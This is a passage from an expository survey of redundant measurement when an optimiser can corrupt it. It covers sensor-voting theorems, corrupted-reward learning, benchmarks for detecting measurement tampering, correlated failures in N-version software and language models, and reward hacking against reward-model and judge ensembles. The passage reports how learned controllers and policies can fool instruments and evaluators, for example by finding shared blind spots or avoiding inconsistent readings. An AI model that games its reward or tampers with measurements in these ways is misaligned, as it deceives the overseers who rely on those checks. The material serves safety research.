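Mishra and colleagues narrow this gap by observing the sensors for longer. They assume that the noise is random, averages to zero and is independent from one reading to the next, so a persistent shift eventually stands out. Their method runs a Kalman filter, a standard procedure that combines noisy readings with a model of the plant, on every possible group of p−k sensors. It then checks whether the predicted and actual readings differ by more than noise alone would produce. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them corrupted, only the uncorrupted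 group passed the check out of the ten possible groups of three.

If the period is long enough, the resulting estimate is very likely to be almost as good as one from p−k correct sensors, though in the worst case these are the least informative group of that size. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker could make the other k sensors read zero. The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 3,003 for 15 sensors with five corrupted, but a guided search was about ten times faster than trying them all.

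The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power, but two of its assumptions fit a learned controller badly. First, the set of corrupted sensors must stay the same throughout, whereas a controller could chill the thermocouples in one operating mode and mist up the infrared sensor's window in another. Second, ordinary errors must average out. The test would treat a thermocouple that has always read three degrees low as attacked, so engineers must either correct the offset through calibration or widen the tolerance, which lets larger corruptions go undetected.

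### When the agent's own reward is the instrument

So far, an outside estimator has collected and compared all the readings. A reinforcement learning agent is usually worse off, because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, which may itself distort the reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses this case. One of its examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

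In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns this into the observed reward, which is the only one the agent sees. The agent's performance still depends on the true reward, and its regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start. A safety cost computed from readings fits the same model, since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

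Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1−r instead of r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

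Let G be the agent's total true reward over t steps in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest possible totals there. In the mirror world the agent gets t−G, and the highest possible total is t−m. The agent's regret is therefore M−G in the original world and G−m in the mirror world. These add up to M−m, so at least one is at least (M−m)/2. Choosing the world where M−m is largest gives the theorem. The robot's reward for standing in the shower might be false and its reward for baking cakes real, or the other way round, and the robot can't learn which from any amount of experience.

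That result places no limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues reach a more surprising one by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can never get trapped, and that states with a high true reward are common. Even then, they construct cases in which an agent that maximizes observed reward does almost as badly as possible. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does equally badly. With ten risky states, both lose 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. They fail because each state is the only source of information about itself, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that appears excellent.

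Learning becomes possible when the agent can observe a state's reward from other states. The theorem in section 4.2 of the paper assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that two limits hold on the corruption. Observations made from certain safe states are always right, and at most q of the remaining states give wrong ones. The agent can then learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of the following is true:

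- the agent can observe that state's reward from at least one safe state;
- the agent can observe that state's reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition applies the 2k+1 rule to viewpoints instead of sensors. At most q viewpoints can be wrong and all the correct ones agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. As with sensors, agreement among q+1 viewpoints is also enough. The paper's example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second is left with three possible pairs of true rewards. An agent that can see both rewards from each state, and sees 0 and 1 both times, is left with only that pair, because any other would require both states to be corrupt.

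"Finite" should not be mistaken for fast. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and its time limit grows exponentially. With 100 states, two actions and ten steps at most between any two states on average, the formula gives about 4×10¹³ steps. The theorem matters more for the kind of information it calls for. A careful human evaluation of a recorded situation qualifies, because the evaluator is not in the situation being judged. In the reactor, a laboratory could analyse the product afterwards and estimate how hot it had been. (The paper's other remedy, quantilisation, makes the agent choose at random among highly rated options.)

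### Counting causes of error

All of these theorems take the cap as given. For random faults, a cap of one is often reasonable, since two sensors seldom break independently in the same month. But suppose the reactor's controller can also set the speed of a stirrer, and one stirring pattern draws cooler liquid around both thermocouples. That one action corrupts two of the three sensors, so a designer who planned for one corrupted sensor would wrongly trust the majority.

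Engineers therefore have to count separate causes of error. If one cause can corrupt up to m instruments, correcting for it takes 2m+1 instruments. The stirring pattern corrupts two sensors, so five are enough if the pattern cannot affect the other three. If engineers instead reach five by adding two thermocouples beside the existing ones, the pattern corrupts four sensors, and correction would take nine. The infrared sensor stays in the minority however many thermocouples they add there.

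It is more honest to combine the thermocouples into one reading first. The reactor then has two instruments, which can reveal one cause of error but cannot correct it. Correction requires a third instrument whose reading neither stirring nor heat radiation can distort, perhaps one that infers the temperature from vapour pressure. m can be large even when no one is searching for a shared weakness, as with the nine level transmitters that failed together in the Norwegian survey.

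Everitt and colleagues consider their cap natural for sensory errors, which depend on where the agent is when it makes an observation, but less natural for errors that depend on what is being judged. If every evaluator misjudges the same kind of situation, observing it from many places only repeats the mistake, and all the viewpoints are corrupt instead of a few. They suggest analysing systematic human misjudgement under different assumptions.

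Search can also push the number of corrupted instruments past the cap, since training can add one cause of error to another. That number then depends on how long training lasts and which actions are rewarded, so past failures are a poor guide to it. It is better to base the cap on what the agent can physically affect. If no setting of the valves, heater or stirrer can disturb an instrument, more training will not disturb it either. The theorem's first condition shows that one instrument that engineers know to be correct is enough to recover the truth, which makes a vote unnecessary. But it is hard to know that an instrument is correct, because engineers can overlook a way to disturb it, as they could have overlooked the stirring pattern.

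### Disagreement as a trace of tampering

Engineers who cannot be sure of the cap can still look for signs of tampering with the instruments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that manipulate several measurements to make it look as if they have reached a goal. Its argument starts from what happens when such an attempt fails.

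Suppose two cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, both cameras show an empty vault. If an attempt to fake the footage fails, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Disagreement between measurements can therefore be a sign of failed tampering, since honest failure tends to make them all bad together. Successful tampering produces no disagreement, but the same strategy carried out slightly worse might have. A model that predicts the measurements might contain some sign of that possibility, which a detector could look for.

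The reactor has the same structure. Cooling just one thermocouple slightly increases the controller's reward, but a thermocouple that is much colder than its neighbour is easy to notice. A search that shifts one sensor at a time therefore produces disagreement along the way. The stirring pattern cools both thermocouples together, so they don't disagree and only the infrared sensor can reveal the problem.

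Roger and colleagues have doubts about their own argument because some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The argument also fails if someone other than the AI system attacks the measurements, because the readings can then be inconsistent even when the system has protected them. More tentatively, they suggest that measurements may agree either because the diamond is there or because several separate fakes happen to match. A detector that could follow how a model arrives at its predictions might tell these cases apart.

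How strongly a disagreement suggests tampering depends on how often honest runs also produce one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve tampering. If half of those 100 and 1% of the honest runs show a disagreement, there are 50 disagreements from tampering and 99 from honest runs, so the probability that a given disagreement indicates tampering is 34%. If 20% of honest runs show one, that probability falls to 2.5%. If training has removed all the clumsy attempts, so that tampering and honest runs each produce disagreement 1% of the time, a disagreement provides no evidence of tampering.

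### Four tests of tampering detection

To test detectors, Roger and colleagues built four datasets. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector does not see in training. The measurements always match the true answer in the trusted part of each dataset, but not always in the untrusted part. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the true answer is also positive, and a fake positive if it is negative. A fake positive is a joint blind spot.

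Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score excludes examples with an openly negative measurement, since those need no special detector. The researchers also trained detectors on the true answers to estimate the highest achievable score.

| Dataset | True question | Measurements | Best results without the true answers | Does failed tampering leave clear evidence? |
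|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program has run? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines | Yes, though less realistically |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | Bank website, call to the bank, analysis of transactions | A probe for inconsistency does best but is far from perfect | Yes |
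| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Positive emotion, predictions and a film reference in a rewritten text | The same probe beats the baselines but stays below the ceiling | No |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten test cases | No method beats the simplest baselines | No |

A fake positive in the vault dataset can require several tricks. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The program also replaces the functions that report the vault's shine and contents, so both still indicate a diamond. A fake positive in the programming dataset can be much simpler. A function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number, and it passes both of its tests, 1+1 and 2+2.

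The inconsistency probe directly applies the argument about failed tampering. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They hoped the classifier would also flag tampering that had fully succeeded. Other methods searched for examples unlike the trusted ones, or removed the information about whether all the measurements were positive and searched what remained.

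The inconsistency probe was the best method on the stories and clearly beat the baselines on text properties. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the vault and story datasets, so the ranking is more dependable than the size of the gap to the ceiling. Some baselines scored below 0.5 on the stories, meaning they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

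The complete failure on programs fits the argument, because a program with an ordinary bug often fails some tests and passes others, so conflicting results are not a sign of tampering. The text properties dataset also lacks clear evidence of failed tampering, yet the probe still helped there, so the presence of such evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The programming task was also hard for other reasons. The model predicted individual test results poorly, and even detectors trained on the true answers scored low. Four artificial datasets, tested with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, are too few to separate these explanations.

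The study used fixed datasets, and the researchers created the mismatches themselves through hand-written code templates, prompts and lists of conditions. Because nothing was trained to avoid detection, the scores describe only tampering that has not adapted to the detector, and the researchers recommend testing against agents that benefit from evading it. They also warn that a policy in training has an incentive to avoid inconsistent readings, so the examples a detector most needs may become rare just as tampering becomes common.

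They suggest keeping up the supply of partial tampering examples by writing them by hand, or by training a copy of the policy in a safer environment with a weaker penalty for inconsistency and collecting what it does. For the reactor, that would mean running a copy of the controller in a simulator where sensor disagreement is penalized only lightly, and recording which actions make the readings disagree. The simulator would have to model the liquid around each thermocouple, or the copy could not find the stirring pattern.

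## Do instruments of different kinds have different blind spots?

Disagreement between instruments exposes a corrupted one only if another still reads correctly in the same state. Engineers rely on diversity for this because they expect different kinds of instrument to go wrong in different states. Researchers have tested that expectation most thoroughly on software, because many people can write the same program separately and a computer can run every version on the same inputs.

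### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The usual reliability calculation assumes the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program took simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results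 with those of a program they trusted.

The programs were individually very reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But two or more failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two of those. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed.

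Many of the shared faults were subtle. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of those angles. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

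Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that groups of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average would have been about 0.000001. Reliability also varied widely between groups, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) in *Modelling software design diversity*.

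Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's task was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults is weak evidence that programs won't fail together. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

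The reply's best evidence is a NASA experiment that also found that programs did not fail independently, using 20 programs developed in much the same way as UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reached this conclusion. The reply is convincing on independence, but all of these experiments used students, so it remains unclear how strongly failures would be correlated in programs written by professionals.

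*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. Of 69 candidate programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, 48 passed the acceptance test. By Shape of Code's calculation, independent failures would have produced 6 cases of joint failure among the Pascal programs, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The similarity across languages suggests that the programs had trouble with the same parts of the task or its specification.

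### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this. Of all the programs that people might write for a task, a proportion θ(x) fails on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

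Two separately chosen programs both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². On a random input, the probability that both fail is therefore

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the estimate for independent failures. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

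Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. E[θ] is then 0.001, so assuming independence gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ that two programs both fail. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times higher. If an agent always picks the hard inputs, the probability is 0.1² = 10⁻², or 10,000 times the estimate that assumes independence. The second program still reduces failures tenfold, because only one program in ten fails on a given hard input.

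That tenfold reduction is an average over all the pairs of programs that people might have written. Once a particular pair is installed, each program either fails on a given input or doesn't. If both fail on even one input, an agent that finds that input can use it to defeat both programs every time.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a model by Hughes in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. Consider two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail 1% of the time. If instead 10% of environments stop every pump of that type and the others stop none, the two pumps always fail together, but each still fails 10% of the time, so one pump's failure record cannot show which case applies.

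### Methods with different weaknesses

So far, the programs differ only because different people happened to write them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider developers who deliberately use different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input may then be hard under one method and easy under the other, so each method has its own θ. The probability that both programs fail is

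E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

Such a negative covariance is possible but difficult to rely on. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in a rather contrived comparison based on an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable software, experiments cannot justify even assuming independence.

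Negative covariance is also the wrong goal when an agent chooses the inputs. Suppose again that A and B each have θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, but that their hard inputs overlap only partly.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail, random inputs | Both fail, agent picks from the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| 1% (equivalent to independence) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
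| 0.1% (negative covariance) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking the overlap between the instruments' blind spots makes them less likely to fail together by chance. But an agent that can reach the overlap is just as successful as long as any of it remains, although a small overlap may take longer to find.

Deliberate diversity can even make a 2oo3 vote worse, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Suppose three unusual operating conditions each occur 1% of the time and never coincide. One type of sensor reads wrongly in the first and second conditions, another in the second and third, and another in the first and third. Each sensor is wrong 2% of the time, but two sensors are wrong in each of the three conditions, so a vote among one sensor of each type is wrong 3% of the time. Three identical sensors would be wrong only 2% of the time. With the diverse set, a 1oo3 rule, under which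 any one sensor can trigger a shutdown, would work in all three conditions because one sensor is always right.

### What different sensors still share

The reactor's thermocouples and infrared sensor work on different principles, so a loose junction in a thermocouple doesn't affect the infrared reading. Such differences make physical failures less likely to coincide, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that design faults in the equipment that processes the signals may still not be independent. Sensors that share physical surroundings can also fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

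For the reactor, an engineer could list the shared features and ask which of them the controller can influence.

| Shared feature | How all three sensors could read low | Could the controller bring this about? |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting | They all measure one part of the vessel while the hottest liquid is elsewhere | Yes, through stirring or cold feed |
| Medium | A crust on the inside of the wall insulates them from the liquid | Yes, if its settings affect how fast the crust forms |
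| Power | A drifting supply voltage lowers all three signals | Perhaps, if the heater uses the same supply |
| Calibration | Staff adjusted them all to match one thermometer that reads low | Not directly, unless they are recalibrated while it operates |
| Fusion software | The program that combines the readings discards or cuts off correct high values | Yes, by creating the conditions that the program handles badly |

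Where an instrument is mounted matters as much as its sensing principle. The stirring pattern cooled both thermocouples, and the infrared sensor could reveal this only because it viewed a different part of the vessel. If engineers had aimed it at the wall beside the thermocouples, the cooler liquid would have lowered its reading too. A third thermocouple on the far side might have revealed the pattern just as well, despite working on the same principle as the other two.

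Calibrating one kind of instrument against another can make them share errors. An infrared sensor needs a setting for how strongly the surface radiates heat, and staff may adjust it until the sensor agrees with a contact thermometer. If that thermometer is one of the reactor's thermocouples, any error in it passes to the infrared sensor. Automatic recalibration would be worse, because a controller that chilled the thermocouples during recalibration could also lower later infrared readings.

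The fusion software can also ignore a working sensor. Many programs reject a reading far from the others, on the reasonable assumption that its sensor is broken. If both thermocouples are loose, such a program would discard the infrared reading, the only one close to the true temperature. Unlike the middle-reading rule, it may also hide the disagreement from the operator.

A sensor that infers temperature from vapour pressure would not depend on the temperature of one patch of wall. But vapour pressure also depends on the composition of the liquid, which the controller changes through the feed. If the controller can add an ingredient that evaporates less readily, the reading could fall while the reactor stays hot. The new sensor might also share the old ones' power supply and software, so it adds protection against only some causes of error.

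The same problem occurs in self-driving cars. Studies of systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, have found that some conditions and objects cause both sensors to fail.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Evidence of shared errors is much easier to collect for language models than for physical sensors. Developers often use a language model as an evaluator, for example to judge whether another system's answer is correct or its behaviour safe. If they distrust one evaluator, they can add a second from another company. The second helps less the more often both are wrong about the same things.

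*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The other collection covered 349 models and 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

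Some shared errors come from a common origin. Two models gave the same wrong answer to almost all the questions that both missed, about 22% of the total, although they came from different companies and the researchers knew of no public link between them. Having a different developer is therefore weak evidence that a second evaluator will make different errors.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for whether the models came from the same company. In the collection of 71 models, their regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Sharing a company adds only about two percentage points. In the larger collection, a shared company adds about seven points and a shared architecture about eight, more than the five added by above-average accuracy in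 both models. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That study used a measure that also takes account of the probabilities models assign to each answer.

At least two things could explain why more accurate models share a larger proportion of their mistakes. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Also, some answer keys are wrong, so accurate models that give the same correct answer are all marked as making the same error. In either case, better models make fewer mistakes overall, so joint mistakes can become rarer while making up a larger share of the total. Littlewood raised the same possibility for hardware, where the beta factor might rise as components become more reliable.

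The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second evaluator will repeat the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure. It takes all cases where at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on 24 of those 40. The first measure is 24/40, or 60%. At least one model is wrong on 160 questions, so the broader measure is 24/160, or 15%.

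Neither percentage applies directly to a safety evaluator that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". If two such evaluators are both wrong, they must have given the same answer, so all 40 joint errors would count. The important comparison is then between those 40 and the 10 expected if the models erred independently.

Many evaluators give a score instead of a yes or no. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much the models have in common, because fit is partly a matter of opinion and an unusual human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

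Later evidence also suggests that adding models is a poor substitute for finding a good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, though giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have reduced it.

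Shared errors matter most when the evaluator resembles the system it judges. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and treated the judge's answer as correct. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge gave it too. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. None of these models had been trained to satisfy the judge, so the overestimates came entirely from mistakes they already shared.

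## What happens when a policy is trained against several evaluators?

The shared mistakes of language models described so far were found using fixed sets of questions. When an evaluator's score is part of the reward, training can also steer a policy towards the evaluator's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through flaws in the measurement instead of doing the task well. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of software evaluator. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how much people would like a new one. A judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to score a response.

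These evaluators can stand in for redundant sensors. Researchers can easily copy them, combine them under any rule and train against them repeatedly. On some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can also measure the true quality that the scores should track. The robot experiments by Opryshko and colleagues used simulated sensor faults, but each robot had one fault to exploit, so the experiments cannot show how redundant sensors would have changed the results.

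Evaluators differ from well-placed reactor sensors in several ways that, on balance, probably make them easier to fool. All the evaluators read the same text, which is like mounting every sensor on one patch of the vessel wall. A policy can write a different sentence without using up any material, whereas chilling a thermocouple takes cold feed. An evaluator's score is often the whole reward, while the reactor's sensors only limit a controller whose main reward is accurate. Most ensembles (groups of evaluators used together) also average their scores, so a single very wrong score can move the result. The reactor avoids this by using the middle reading.

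### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a panel that averages the scores of J judges. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J) = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff = J/(1 + (J−1)ρ)

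J_eff, the effective number of judges, is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the panel's. With ρ = 0.5, five judges count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and twenty count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As more judges are added, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with ρ = 0.5 never counts as more than two independent judges.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
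|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The limit for identical sensors, 1/β, has the same form. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between résumé ratings, which would put the limit for judges near 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab also tested a panel of four real reward models from three model families. The panel was worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores for this test, so they measured errors against a reward model from a fourth family. Any noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all four judges share, so the panel may be worth somewhat more than 1.5 judges.

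### What selection adds

The variance describes a panel's error on a typical response, which is not what a search returns. In best-of-K selection, a generator writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. The panel is likely to overrate that response, since a positive error makes a response more likely to be selected.

Let z be the panel's average error on a response and v its variance. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. For any positive number t, e^(t × max z) cannot exceed the sum of e^(tz) over all K responses, and the assumption limits the expected value of each term to e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

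E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most this much, apart from any fixed offset that the panel adds to every response. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available response's by at most 2√(2v log K) on average.

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and K = 32 responses, the bound on the overstatement is 2.63 for one judge, 2.04 for five and 1.91 for twenty. Generating 53 responses instead of 32 raises the bound for twenty judges back to 2.04. Going from a thousand responses to a million raises the bound by only 41%.

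This slow growth occurs only if the responses come from a distribution in which the errors average to zero. Training breaks that condition, because a controller that has learned to chill the thermocouples gets a low reading at every step, so the errors no longer cancel. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions after each reaction. They state that the bound does not cover training in which this fails.

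The bounds are loose even for simple selection. In simulations with bell-curve errors, across 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12% of its bound.

A panel may only slightly improve the choice of answer, as a test on school mathematics problems shows. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and panels drawn from five reward models each chose one. Choosing by the average score of all five gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The reduction in overstatement was much clearer. Afrin and Shihab tried five other rules, including taking the lowest score and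 penalizing disagreement, and none clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the selection task was unusually hard.

### An error that every judge shares

If five judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it deserves an 8 or whether it deserves a 4 and all five judges overrated it.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example. Let h be any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero. If we add h to each response's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the shared error changes, but all the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them. More responses or more judges of the same kind therefore cannot remove the ambiguity. Everitt and colleagues used a similar construction for their mirror worlds.

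Disagreement between the judges measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. Split each error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that belongs to one judge, and assume that these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J−1)/J

In two hypothetical panels of five, every judge's error has a variance of 1. In the first panel, the errors are uncorrelated, so disagreement is 0.8 and the average error has a variance of 0.2. In the second, a shared component accounts for 0.8 of each judge's variance, so disagreement is only 0.16 but the average error has a variance of 0.84. The second panel disagrees one-fifth as much, yet its average error has about four times the variance, because disagreement doesn't measure error that all the judges share. Roger and colleagues' search for traces of failed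 tampering has the same limit if every attempt misleads all the instruments equally.

Finding a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel, but noise in that evidence looks like a shared error, as noted above. A second outside reference can correct for the noise if its errors are independent of the first reference's errors and of the judges'. The analyst measures the panel's error against each reference and computes the covariance of the two results, which cancels the independent noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining references that work differently, such as an exact checker and a judge that is not on the panel.

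Such references are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned references from different families and found that the references' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Guaranteeing a limit on the panel's error also takes a lot of data. They tried to certify an upper limit from 80 pairs of mathematics answers, but the allowance for sampling error was too large for the result to be informative. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

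### Ensembles in training

To test how much the origin of an ensemble's members matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of five reward models built from the same language model with ensembles built from five different ones. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Within each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each language model by training it further on human judgements with different seeds.

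The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when choosing among new responses. Given 16 candidates, two reward models built from different original models scored different responses highest more than half the time.

Differences between the reward models made ensembles useful. In best-of-K selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built from one original model and 90% for an ensemble built from five.

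Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than selection did. In some runs, the larger model's score fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles whose members came from the same original model, and rarely with ensembles whose members came from five different ones. However, the larger model had learned from the same human judgements as the others, and a separate language model used as a judge detected more reward hacking.

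Some errors survived in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were formatted as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training on factual accuracy made them short and removed numbers. All five members rewarded these changes, so averaging could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the policy far from the examples the reward models had learned from, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The reactor's sensors have a cruder version of this weakness, since none of the three reads above 250 °C.

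A more recent comparison has not overturned that result. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained small policies against a single reward model, against ensembles of four, and against one model made by merging eight internal parts. They tracked quality with a larger reference model. With the single reward model, the reference score rose early and then collapsed. The merged model generally did better than the ensembles, but its reference score also peaked and then declined. All of these evaluators were weak, and the best merged version matched human preferences on only 58% to 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The reference model had also learned from the same preference data as the others.

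Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test because solutions can be checked against the right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model without showing it the answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In the first experiment, the policy evaluated itself. Its true accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as with a reward based on the real answers.

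When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

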